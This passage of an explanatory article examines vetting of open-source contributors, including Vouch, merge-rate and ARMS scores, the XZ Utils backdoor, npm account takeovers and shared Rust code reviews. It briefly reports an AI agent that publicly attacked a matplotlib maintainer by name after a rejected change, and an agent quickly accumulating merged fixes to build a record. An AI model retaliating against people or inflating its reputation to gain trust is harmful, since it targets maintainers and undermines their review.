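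There is even less evidence of how well Vouch works. Ghostty's guide gives the project's reasons for using it, but not how many pull requests the bot has closed or how many of those came from people who could have contributed something useful. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether maintainers saved time because the tool filtered out bad code or because fewer people contributed overall.

### Scoring people on their record

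Vouch requires someone to decide on every newcomer. Other tools try to avoid this by scoring contributors on their past activity. One is 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg*, which its developers present as an alternative to vouching by hand. It looks up whoever opened a pull request and posts a rating alongside the request, but skips anyone who already has a merged pull request in the project.

The first version of Good Egg built a graph of each person's contributions to other projects and ranked people with a personalised graph score, much like PageRank starting from a seed. The second combined this score with the person's merge rate and the age of their account. The third version, now the default, uses only the merge rate:

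merge rate = merged pull requests ÷ (merged + closed pull requests)

If 45 of someone's pull requests were merged and 15 were closed without merging, their merge rate is 45/60, or 0.75. By default, Good Egg requires 0.7 for high trust and 0.3 for medium trust. People with little or no history get a low or unknown rating, and the documentation advises maintainers to review their work by hand. Good Egg also flags accounts less than a year old because newer accounts had lower merge rates in its developers' validation data, but the flag does not affect the score.

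The merge rate is easy to understand and hard to raise with fake endorsements, because a maintainer has to accept each pull request. However, it treats all merged pull requests alike, so fixing a spelling mistake counts as much as repairing an encryption library. An attacker could also raise their rate by creating projects and merging their own pull requests into them, unless the tool excludes such projects. And if a maintainer merges a backdoor by mistake, the attacker's merge rate goes up.

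A low rate doesn't necessarily mean bad work either. Maintainers close pull requests for many reasons, including a change of plans or someone else fixing the problem first. Using Vouch and Good Egg together could be especially unfair to newcomers. If Vouch closes someone's first pull request because nobody has vouched for them, Good Egg may count it as a failure even though no human read the code.

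The company Superagent sells another kind of score. Its *Contributor Trust* weights identity at 25%, behaviour at 45% and the content of contributions at 30%. It also checks old pull requests for signs of malicious intent and subtracts 12 points if it finds concrete evidence at its "caution" level. Ordinary security mistakes do not lower the score unless there is evidence of deception. A careless but honest programmer could therefore score well, which is fine as long as maintainers don't treat the score as a measure of competence.

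### ARMS and security skill

ARMS, the system that Kalu and colleagues proposed, is instead meant to estimate how good someone is at writing and maintaining secure software, without judging their intentions. Kalu and colleagues focus on security because maintainers can check most other things with tests. A test can show whether a change makes a program sort names correctly, but no test can show that the program has no security holes.

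They propose seven signals, mostly based on information that GitHub already makes available.

| Signal | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in code | How serious the flaws in someone's code are, and how long they take to fix |
| Vulnerable dependencies | How many of their projects use packages with known flaws, and for how long |
| Code scanning | Whether they use GitHub's security scans and deal with the alerts |
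| Integrity guarantees | How many of their projects sign their code |
| Branch protection | Whether their projects block unauthorised changes to important code |
| Security policy | Whether people can report vulnerabilities to them privately |
| Automated workflows | Whether their projects automatically run required checks |

The first two signals describe what a person has done, and the other five describe how a project is set up. ARMS would count those five only for someone who controls the project's settings. This restriction is fair, but it leaves little evidence about contributors who send good patches to others' projects but have no project of their own.

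ARMS would calculate a score for each signal *s* from a person *a*'s contributions. Each contribution *e* provides some evidence, *f*ₛ(*e*), which the system multiplies by an exposure factor, W1(*e*). Exposure depends on how many people use the project, so work on a popular library counts for more than work on an abandoned one. The system adds up the results and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1:

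Scoreₛ(*a*) = Norm(Σ W1(*e*) · *f*ₛ(*e*)), added up over all of *a*'s contributions.

It then combines the seven scores into one:

R₀(*a*) = Σ αₛ · Scoreₛ(*a*), added up over the seven signals.

The weight αₛ determines how much each signal matters. Kalu and colleagues have not chosen the weights, which could be equal, set by experts, or estimated from past security incidents.

Two more factors adjust the total. Tenure, W2, reflects how long someone has had an account and contributed, so that a short history doesn't produce too much confidence. Centrality, W3, reflects how well connected the person is to other developers and how long those connections took to form. One option is to multiply:

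R₁(*a*) = R₀(*a*) · Calibrate(W2(*a*), W3(*a*)).

Suppose each of the seven signals has a weight of 1/7. Ana scores 0.9 for vulnerabilities in her code, 0.8 for dependencies and 0.5 for each of the other five. Her scores add up to 4.2, so R₀ is 0.6. If she is fairly new and the adjustment for tenure and centrality is 0.8, R₁ is 0.48. The system could then compare R₁ with other developers' scores and report, for example, that she ranks above 60% of them.

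The adjustment makes sense as a measure of confidence but not of skill, since Ana's new account doesn't make her code less secure. Kalu and colleagues mention that the score and the confidence in it could instead be reported separately. This would let a maintainer distinguish a promising newcomer from an experienced developer with a mediocre record, when both might get a combined score of 0.48.

ARMS would suggest how to review contributors' work but would not accept or reject anyone by itself. For people with short histories, it would suggest extra review or smaller pull requests. For someone with a low score who wants to change widely used software, it might suggest that two people review the work, or that the contributor start with less critical parts of the code. People with high scores would get a faster review under the usual rules. The system would show which signals most affected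 the result, and it would treat missing information as unknown, not as a bad sign.

All of this is still a proposal, and there's no evidence yet that someone with an R₀ of 0.8 writes safer code than someone with 0.4. The researchers plan to compare projects whose packages are known to have been attacked with similar projects that had no incident, to test whether the signals could have predicted the attacks. They also want to find out whether projects have fewer vulnerabilities after they adopt practices such as branch protection. In a later study, they would show maintainers made-up profiles of contributors and see how the scores affected their decisions.

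### What happens to newcomers

All these systems make contributing harder for people without a track record. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it made its controls optional. It doesn't estimate how many of these contributors give up.

Supporters of vouching can reply that newcomers were never treated equally. Kalu and colleagues cite several studies in which reviewers favoured contributors they already knew. A newcomer to Ghostty at least has clear instructions and needs to write only a paragraph. Asking for a vouch may also be quicker than waiting for weeks among dozens of AI-generated pull requests. In an earlier version of its AI policy, Ghostty also offered to help junior developers who put AI aside and made a real effort to learn.

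This reply works better for Vouch than for scores. A newcomer can write an introduction today, but can't build a history of merged pull requests without finding maintainers who will read them. If many projects put people with low scores at the back of the queue, newcomers will have trouble getting the merges they need to raise their scores. Good Egg's advice to review people with low scores by hand is sensible, but a maintainer who installed the tool because she had no time for manual review is unlikely to follow it.

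GitHub is considering giving people credit for work other than coding, as the developers of the website software WordPress already do for testing, writing and helping users. Someone who has sorted bug reports for months has shown that they understand a project, even if they have never contributed code. Crediting such work would give newcomers more ways to start. But AI can also produce bug reports and helpful-looking comments, so maintainers would still have to check the quality of the work.

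Scoring may also discourage people who could easily pass. Kalu and colleagues expect some contributors to take part less if they know a system is tracking them, and plan a survey to find out how many. They recommend using ARMS only for important, security-sensitive projects such as the Linux kernel. Most newcomers could then learn on smaller projects without being scored, although their early mistakes there might still count later.

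### Denouncements and privacy

Someone who hasn't been vouched for can ask again, but if Ghostty has denounced someone, bots close all of that person's future interactions with the project, according to its guide. That presumably includes requests for another chance. The list of denounced people is public so that other projects can block them automatically.

Ghostty's guide reserves denouncement for people who repeatedly break the rules or submit poor work. Maintainers can record a reason and can remove someone from the list with a single comment. But Vouch itself has no appeals process, and removing a name from one list doesn't remove it from copies that other projects have made. A project that uses other people's denouncements should at least read the reasons and offer some way to object that the bot won't close.

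Denouncing people also does little to stop determined troublemakers, since they can return under a new name. Under Vouch's usual settings, someone must still vouch for the new account, but a project that blocks only denounced accounts would let it in. A public blacklist therefore mainly burdens people who use one name and care about its reputation, and these are the people most likely to be honest.

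Kalu and colleagues try to avoid public shaming by keeping scores private. Contributors would choose whether to take part and could see what the system shared about them, and maintainers would receive only summaries.

However, privacy makes these systems easier to evade. A contributor with a bad record can decline to take part in ARMS if participation is voluntary and missing information doesn't count against anyone. But participation isn't really voluntary if people are penalized for declining. The researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let people show that they meet a standard without revealing their full history, but someone would still have to choose the standard and decide how to treat people who provide no proof.

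### Agents in search of a record

People will try to game any score that gets them something they want. A Hacker News user pointed out that Vouchbook gave more weight to vouches from projects with many stars, so an attacker could create projects, buy stars for them and use them to vouch for an account. The user suggested a score similar to PageRank that rewards people for vouches from a range of projects. That would help only if the score also started from a set of trusted projects.

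Faking a record of real contributions used to take a lot of work. AI agents have also made this easier. One agent, operating under the name Kai Gritun, tried to get contributions merged quickly. The merges are real, so an agent like this doesn't have to fool any scoring system. If it fixes 30 small mistakes and maintainers accept 27 of the fixes, its merge rate is 90%, higher than that of many experienced developers who attempt harder changes. Good Egg would flag the account as new but still give it a high score.

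An agent's fixes may be useful, and a maintainer may not care who or what wrote them. The problem comes when someone reviews the next, more important change less carefully because the earlier ones were accepted. Merge rates were informative partly because a long list of accepted contributions took someone months of work, but an agent may produce such a list in an afternoon.

Kalu and colleagues propose to limit gaming by giving less weight to old contributions and involving human moderators. The first measure could backfire, as it did in the MeritRank simulations, and AI agents would be particularly good at supplying recent contributions because they work quickly and without breaks.

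Kalu and colleagues describe another agent, which submitted a poor change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in February 2026. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for building autonomous agents. Kalu and colleagues conclude that maintainers may need information about both an agent and the person operating it before trusting either.

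A system like Vouch might have stopped this agent's pull request before anyone had to reject it personally. It could not have prevented the blog post, which appeared outside the project. Vouching may also give people new reasons to retaliate, since maintainers have to turn down requests and may publicly denounce someone. Ghostty's bot can close a pull request without a maintainer reading it, but a maintainer still decides who gets a vouch, and an angry applicant can usually find out who that is.

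## Would a trust network stop a patient infiltrator or a stolen account?

A maintainer can vouch for the wrong person even after working with them for more than a year. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that many Linux systems include, as an unpaid hobby since 2009. He vouched for a contributor using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, who helped him, became co-maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in the software. LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was most likely behind the attack.

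### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the story from emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a small file of editor settings. Jia Tan then sent more patches that look harmless even in hindsight, and Collin began merging them in early 2022.

That April, someone calling himself Jigar Kumar started complaining that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might get a bigger role. When Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer, Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to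 hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Kumar and Ens were probably part of the plot. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. But Collin did have too much to do, and Jia Tan was offering real help.

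By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes without asking, and by March 2023 was building releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's commits, emails and GitHub activity, and found that Jia Tan had set up the project's GitHub organisation and therefore owned it. Only eight of the attacker's commits were malicious. Most of the contributions were documentation and translations, which kept the account active without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

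### The backdoor and its discovery

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository, disguised as test files. Compression programs need odd and damaged files for testing, and nobody expects them to be readable. The next day, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, and the release archive contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden code. The altered script was not in the public repository, so people reading the code there could not have seen what activated the backdoor.

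The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and manages services. The modified version loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded the one from XZ Utils. The backdoor let whoever held a particular private key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

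Jia Tan and an account named Hans Jansen urged Linux distributions to adopt the new versions. They may have been in a hurry, because systemd's developers were about to stop loading the XZ library, which would have defeated the attack.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time, and that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. He wrote in his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), that he had first suspected Debian's own package. By then, few distributions had adopted the malicious versions, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-releases.

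### Three dates, three kinds of vetting

Suppose XZ Utils had required key signatures, kept a Vouch list and consulted ARMS. Vouch did not exist at the time, and ARMS is still a proposal without fixed weights, so the ARMS results given here are guesses.

| Date | Key-signing requirement | Vouch list | ARMS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021: first patch | No known signatures, so rejected | Unknown until Jia Tan wrote an introduction | Low |
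| Late 2022: co-maintainer | Passed if Collin's signature was enough | Already vouched for | Probably middling |
| February 2024: malicious release | Valid signature from a key Collin had signed | No check, because Jia Tan had write access | Probably good |

A key-signing requirement in October 2021 would have kept out Jia Tan, but also nearly every honest newcomer. Vouch would have required an introduction, which someone prepared to write patches for two years could easily have provided.

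Kalu and colleagues conclude that Jia Tan's account would have had a low ARMS score because it dated from January 2021, had little public history and was connected to few other developers. The account did fit this description in October 2021, but so do many honest beginners. The extra review or smaller changes that ARMS suggests for such people would not have helped, because Jia Tan's first patches were already small and harmless.

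A change that Jia Tan submitted to another project, libarchive, in November 2021 might have been a better warning. It replaced a printing function with a less safe one, and the project merged it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call this the first suspicious commit but are not sure it was connected to the backdoor. ARMS would count such a flaw only after someone had recognised it.

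The 2022 promotion was the best chance to stop the attack, but an ordinary key-signing rule would not have stopped it. Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, was part of the XZ community before Jia Tan arrived. James (2024) wrote in *Last rites*, a discussion about removing Jia Tan's key from Gentoo, that Collin had signed the key and that checking a chain of trust would not have helped.

A stricter rule might have stopped the attackers behind Jia Tan. If several developers had needed to meet Jia Tan and see identity documents, as Debian developers usually do, the attackers would have had to send a real person. Lins and colleagues suggest asking for digital proof of identity when a project promotes a contributor to maintainer. They concede that attackers could steal an identity, fool the issuer, or bribe or blackmail someone into lending theirs. An identity check would therefore work best against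 attackers with few resources. It would also endanger some honest people, such as developers of privacy tools that their governments oppose.

A trust network might have been more useful for judging Kumar and Ens. If it had covered the mailing list, Collin could have seen that nobody he knew vouched for the people demanding a new maintainer. He might have given in anyway, since he was struggling and their complaint about slow progress was partly fair.

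By February 2024, vetting would probably have made Jia Tan look more trustworthy. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement about the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious releases. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had included Jia Tan's public key with its XZ package since May 2023. Persson wrote on a Fedora mailing list that either the attacker had prepared for a long time or someone had broken into an honest developer's accounts, but the signatures could not show which.

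By 2024, Jia Tan's account was three years old. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Jia Tan with more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. ARMS would probably have counted these patches in the account's favour, along with the automated checks that Jia Tan had set up for XZ. So the low score that Kalu and colleagues describe fits Jia Tan as a newcomer in 2021, but probably not as a co-maintainer in 2024. They also concede that reputation fails against someone who builds trust deliberately, which describes the attack better than their worked example does.

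In one case, Jia Tan's reputation did help the attack. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests important open-source programs with unusual inputs to find bugs. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked it to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor would later need. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan had a record of contributions to XZ and was one of its listed contacts. OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted it. Because Collin trusted Jia Tan, Jia Tan also nearly gained a role in the Linux kernel. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund alerted Debian, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's compression code.

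### When someone steals the account

Jia Tan earned the reputation that the attack relied on, whereas someone who steals an account uses a reputation that its owner earned honestly.

The 2018 attack on ESLint began with a reused password. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) says the attacker presumably found it in data leaked from another site. The maintainer had not turned on two-factor login, which requires proof of identity besides the password. The attacker published malicious versions of two packages, and the more popular one, eslint-scope, stayed up for about two hours. It stole npm tokens, stored credentials that let a program publish packages without a password. npm's *Incident report* (2018) estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but found no evidence that anyone had used them.

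In September 2025, attackers automated this kind of theft with Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself). CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces it to the package @ctrl/tinycolor. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, the worm then logged in to npm as that developer and published infected versions of their other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that some were from the security company CrowdStrike.

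ChainDrop, a variant of this worm, appears to be the most far-reaching account takeover of 2026. On 4 August, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data storage library. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 compromised packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher number. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly total, not the number of infected computers.

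ChainDrop was also harder to spot than the axios attack in March. Axios normally published new versions through an automated workflow that npm could identify, but the attacker published directly from the stolen account (Datadog Security Labs, 2026). A careful user might have noticed the difference. The ChainDrop attackers instead put their code into keyv's repository and had the project's own workflow release it, so the malicious versions carried valid build records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid records in September.

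All three accounts would have passed a Vouch check, and their owners might have had excellent ARMS scores. Key signing would have helped a little more. If users had required a signature from the ESLint maintainer's private key, the attacker could not have produced one with only the stolen npm password. But malware on a maintainer's computer, as in the axios attack, can often use the key too.

### Safeguards that don't depend on reputation

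A project can require a second person to approve every change. This rule could have stopped the keyv attackers from adding their code directly, unless the stolen account had permission to turn it off. It would have been less certain to stop Jia Tan. On 28 February 2024, Jia Tan disabled one of XZ's security features with a subtle typo in a test program. Collin is listed as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo. Reviewers would also have needed to check the release archive, because the altered build script was only there.

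Small projects may struggle to have two people approve each change. XZ had only one maintainer, Collin, before Jia Tan arrived, and only about ten people were active in its chat channel. A small project might have to find a second reviewer in a hurry, which is how Collin came to rely on Jia Tan. Even with two willing volunteers, an urgent fix may have to wait because one of them is asleep.

Limiting publishing rights reduces the damage from a single theft. ESLint advised projects to check who can publish and keep the number small. The CERT Coordination Center recommends tokens with as few permissions as possible. If a developer maintains 20 packages and uses a separate token for each, a thief who steals one token can infect only one package instead of all 20. But the developer then has more tokens to manage, and malware can steal them all if they are on the same computer. A project with fewer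 publishers is also more likely to be unable to release updates when one is ill or on holiday.

Limiting Jia Tan's rights did help XZ recover. Collin had never given Jia Tan access to the project's main website or its original code server. After the attack, he could move the project back to them and delete the web address that led to the site Jia Tan controlled.

Users can also wait before installing new versions. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* quotes advice to observe an "incubation period" so that others have time to find problems. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of eslint-scope and axios, which were available for only two or three hours. Avoiding the XZ backdoor would have required a wait of more than a month, since Freund reported it 33 days after version 5.6.0 came out.

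Recommending that users wait before installing new releases takes a volunteer project almost no effort, but waiting delays security fixes as well as malware. It also depends on someone else installing the releases first. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was using a test version of Debian. If everyone had waited a month, the slow logins might have gone unnoticed until then.

### Withdrawing trust after an attack

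In 2018, npm removed the malicious version of eslint-scope within two hours, but took about eight hours from its release to revoke the tokens it might have stolen. To be safe, npm revoked every user's older tokens, so all users had to log in again and create new ones. This inconvenienced thousands of people, but it would also have cut off any stolen token that nobody knew about. A central registry can do this in a day, whereas in a web of trust each user would have to learn about the theft and stop accepting the key.

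GitHub reacted to the XZ backdoor by suspending both Jia Tan and Collin. It didn't restore Collin's account until 2 April, so the project's innocent maintainer was locked out for several days when users most needed him. Gentoo scheduled the removal of Jia Tan's key for 29 June, three months after Freund's warning. None of Gentoo's packages still used the key, which made this delay less serious.

Revoking Jia Tan's access left the earlier contributions in the software. Collin had to review almost three years of them to find out which were malicious, and he published clean releases only at the end of May. This review was probably the most demanding part of the recovery for a volunteer.

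People may also not know which vouches to withdraw. Collin's signature on Jia Tan's key may still be accurate, since the key did belong to the person who had worked with him under that name. He misjudged that person, but a PGP signature does not record that judgement. When an account is stolen, by contrast, people should revoke the stolen credentials but keep trusting the owner. Denouncing the account on a shared Vouch list could punish the victim in every project that uses the list, even after they have recovered the account.

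### Does AI make long deceptions cheaper?

Kalu and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the effort it takes to earn trust deliberately. AI could reduce that effort. Przymus and Durieux found signs that Jia Tan already used a grammar checker and translation software to find easy things to contribute. They expect language models to let an attacker automate more of this work for less money. AI is well suited to writing documentation and translations, which made up most of Jia Tan's contributions, and to answering users' questions politely for two years.

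AI can't make an account older, and Jia Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to merging changes independently. But one attacker could run many accounts at once. If one in 50 fake contributors became a maintainer, an attacker with a single account would probably fail, but an attacker with 200 accounts could expect about four to succeed and could then abandon the rest.

There is little evidence yet that anyone has used AI to win a maintainer's confidence over years. The agent known as Kai Gritun showed only that software can get contributions accepted quickly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like, which has more to do with disguising code than befriending maintainers.

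The evidence is slightly better for short deceptions. In the account copied by Solar Designer, the axios maintainer said that the attackers had cloned the likeness of a company's founder. The attack took about two weeks from first contact to malicious release. The maintainer compared the attackers' approach to one in a Google report on social engineering with AI, but did not say whether AI produced the likeness. People could have staged the rest of the deception by hand.

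Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody builds a reputation from them. Honest contributors might comply, but an attacker would present the AI's work as their own. Like Kalu and colleagues, Przymus and Durieux also suggest looking for unusual patterns in what people contribute and when. But Jia Tan behaved much like an enthusiastic volunteer. Suppose a detector catches all ten infiltrators among 100,000 honest contributors but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Maintainers would have to investigate 1,010 people, 1,000 of them innocent.

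## Can users share code reviews instead of opinions about people?

Users can read the code they are about to run instead of investigating its contributors. Few have time to read all of it, but they can share the work. If Ana reads version 2.3 of a package and vouches for it, other people can rely on her review without knowing anything about the author. If an attacker then steals the author's account and publishes version 2.4, Ana's vouch does not cover it. Users still have to trust Ana to read carefully and report her findings honestly.

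Two tools, cargo-crev and cargo-vet, let users of the programming language Rust share code reviews. Rust packages are called crates, and their registry is Crates.io.

### cargo-crev

A cargo-crev review records a crate's name, version and hash, so it applies only to those exact files. The reviewer states how thoroughly they read the code and how well they understood it, choosing high, medium, low or none for each, and gives an overall rating. They sign the review with a key they generated themselves and publish it in a public Git repository. The sample review in the documentation for Crev, the general format behind the tool, has high marks for both thoroughness and understanding, but a user who looked only at the marks would miss that its comment begins "I'm the author".

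Reviewers also sign statements of how far they trust each other, using the same four levels. As cargo-crev's *Trust and Web of Trust* explains, the software starts from the user's own key and follows these statements outwards. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and if several chains lead to the same reviewer, the strongest one counts:

trust in a reviewer = the maximum, over all chains, of the lowest level in the chain.

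Suppose Ana gives Ben low trust and Dev medium trust, and both give Carla high trust. Carla gets low trust through Ben and medium trust through Dev, so Ana's trust in Carla is medium. Ana can choose which reviews to count by setting a minimum for the reviewer's trust level, thoroughness and understanding. She can also limit how far the chains of trust reach and require more than one review per crate.

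Like other metrics based on single chains, this rule lets one deceived member bring in any number of fake accounts. Requiring three reviews gives Ana little protection, because one attacker can write all three from fake accounts. She can avoid this by counting only reviews from people she trusts directly, but she will probably find far fewer of them. Crev's developers say it is an open question how to calculate trust in the wider network.

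### cargo-vet

Cargo-crev influenced Mozilla's development of cargo-vet, according to Mozilla's *FAQ*. A project using cargo-vet names the organisations whose reviews, or audits, it accepts. Mozilla's Firefox browser imports audits from Google and the Bytecode Alliance, among others, as Searchfox's *cargo-vet config file* shows. Imports do not chain, so Firefox does not automatically accept the audits that Google accepts from others.

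Whenever someone adds or updates a dependency, cargo-vet checks for an audit that meets the project's criteria. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two. A crate is "safe-to-run" if developers can run it on their own machines without surprises such as cryptocurrency mining. It is "safe-to-deploy" if it will not introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. Auditors don't have to check all of a crate's logic, so a crate that sometimes returns wrong results could still pass.

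Projects can add their own criteria, which lets them trust different people with different judgements. At Fuchsia, Google's operating system project, any trusted developer may certify that a crate meets the two built-in criteria, but normally only specialists may rate its unsafe code. Rust's compiler cannot rule out memory errors in unsafe code, so reviewing it takes particular skill.

cargo-vet also reduces the amount of reading. If someone has already audited an earlier version, a developer can review only the difference between the two. Crates that nobody has read can go on a list of exemptions. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* puts the setup time at about five minutes, because the tool initially exempts every existing dependency.

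### An invented project with 100 dependencies

Elm is an imaginary project that depends on 100 crates of 2,000 lines each. Imported audits cover the exact versions of 55 of them. For another 30, someone its developers trust has audited an earlier version, and about 100 lines of each have changed since. Nobody has audited the remaining 15, so the developers read five and exempt ten.

| What Elm's developers do | Crates they must read | Lines they must read |
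|---|---|---|
| Read everything themselves | 100 | 200,000 |
| Import audits for 55 crates | 45 | 90,000 |
| Read only the differences in 30 crates | 45 | 33,000 |
| Exempt 10 crates | 35 | 13,000 |

Difference reviews save 57,000 lines of reading. Exemptions save another 20,000, but only by leaving ten crates unread, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. Exemptions are still useful if Elm's developers review every later change to those crates, because they can catch malicious code in the changes, though not code that was already there. The same is true of any difference review whose starting version was badly audited.

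The share that imports cover here is plausible only if other projects use and audit the same crates. Mozilla compared Firefox, the Rust compiler and wasmtime, a program for running WebAssembly code, and found that each had between 310 and 406 dependencies. About half of each project's dependencies appeared in at least one of the other two, and 107 appeared in all three.

Code review systems can also make exceptions that rely on trust in authors. For example, cargo-vet lets a project accept a particular publisher's releases of a crate without an audit of each version. In Mozilla's *cargo-vet audits file*, one developer approves releases of an audio crate published from his own account between 2019 and early 2026, explaining that he wrote most of the crate and that Mozilla developers reviewed the rest. This is reasonable and saves work, but anyone who had stolen his account during that time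 could have published a release that cargo-vet would have accepted.

### How much code has anyone reviewed?

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how much of the code in package updates had been reviewed within the projects themselves. They took up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries and could analyse 24,944 of those updates. For each changed line, they looked for signs on GitHub that someone other than the author had approved it.

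| Registry | Median share of changed code reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no reviewed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The npm figures may be too low, because many npm packages contain generated code that the researchers could not trace to its source. But the test was generous in counting a change as reviewed if one account wrote it and another merged or committed it, even if nobody left a comment. It would count the typo Jia Tan used to disable a security feature in XZ Utils as reviewed, because Collin was listed as the committer.

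About 20% of the updates also contained at least one file that was missing from the project's public repository. Most of these files were probably harmless, such as code generated during the build, but the altered build script in XZ Utils reached users in the same way. Reviewers therefore need to read the published package, and cargo-vet helps them find it.

Few users regularly make up for missing reviews by reviewing code themselves. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers and found that only 24% often reviewed dependencies before adding or updating them, while about half often considered the contributors' reputation.

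### Reviewing less when the author is well connected

A measure of reputation might help developers decide what to read. Imtiaz, Shabrina and Williams (2023), in *Trusting code in the wild*, built a network of 6,949 developers from 1,644 Rust packages. They linked two developers if one had reviewed the other's code or both had edited the same file within 30 days. They then rated how well connected each developer was (their centrality) by combining five measures, including PageRank and the number of direct collaborators.

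To test the rating, they asked developers how carefully they would review code from ten named people. Of the 196 who answered for all ten, 118 would review everyone's code equally carefully. The other 78 tended to say they would review code from more central developers less carefully. In the later survey, Hamer and colleagues found that centrality explained at most 13% of the variation in how carefully people reviewed dependencies. They still recommended that registries and GitHub give developers a reputation badge based on centrality.

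These results show whom developers trust, but they don't show whose code is safe. The network also overstates how well people know each other. In 38% of the cases where it linked a respondent to one of the named developers, the respondent had never heard of that developer.

Also, if users skip code because its author is central, nobody but the author may ever read some of it. Imtiaz and colleagues found that the most central 10% of developers had written 78% of the commits that nobody had reviewed.

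### How widely do people use the two tools?

cargo-crev has struggled to attract reviewers. An undated forum post, *"Rust code reviews" web site for cargo-crev*, counted more than 900 reviews of more than 500 crates. Crates.io hosted about 92,000 packages by early 2023. In another undated discussion, *What do you think about Crev Code REView?*, one of Crev's authors wrote that too few people were submitting reviews. The author had not yet noticed any dishonest reviewers but expected attackers to come eventually.

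cargo-vet appears to have done better, probably because companies already need to check their dependencies and can pay people to do it. DepScope's *cargo-vet*, a page last updated in January 2026, lists 45,897 downloads a week. This is not a count of users, since automated systems may download the tool every time they run a check. The two tools' reviews are also not entirely separate. According to mini_vet's *Minimal cargo-vet client*, programs can obtain reviews from cargo-crev, Debian and Guix, another Linux distribution, in cargo-vet's format.

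### What AI reviewers find

Both tools were designed on the assumption that few people are willing to read code, but AI has made reading it much easier. Sergey Davidoff, who leads the Rust Secure Code Working Group, reported using GPT-5.5 to find dozens of issues in widely used crates (*The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, 2026).

The most detailed evidence comes from *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), in which AI agents audited crates that let Rust programs use C or C++ libraries. The Rust compiler can't check the library code, so a mistake in such a crate can let an otherwise safe Rust program corrupt memory. Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of one crate, git2, using Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with different instructions. The agents reported 838 findings, many of them duplicates, and an AI judge rated only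 one false. With full instructions, an audit cost about $10 with Claude and $3 with DeepSeek.

The agents were less reliable at checking everything. Without specific instructions, none found a new flaw in the documented conditions for calling unsafe functions safely. One DeepSeek audit found nothing beyond the project's public issue list. Momeu and Sen could not calculate what share of the flaws the agents missed, since nobody knows how many git2 contains. They also studied programming mistakes, so their results don't show how often an agent would notice a carefully hidden backdoor.

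AI reviewers can also misjudge how serious a flaw is. In an audit of cryptographic code by the security company zkSecurity, the AI rated a flaw as medium severity, but human experts recognised it as a well-known critical flaw.

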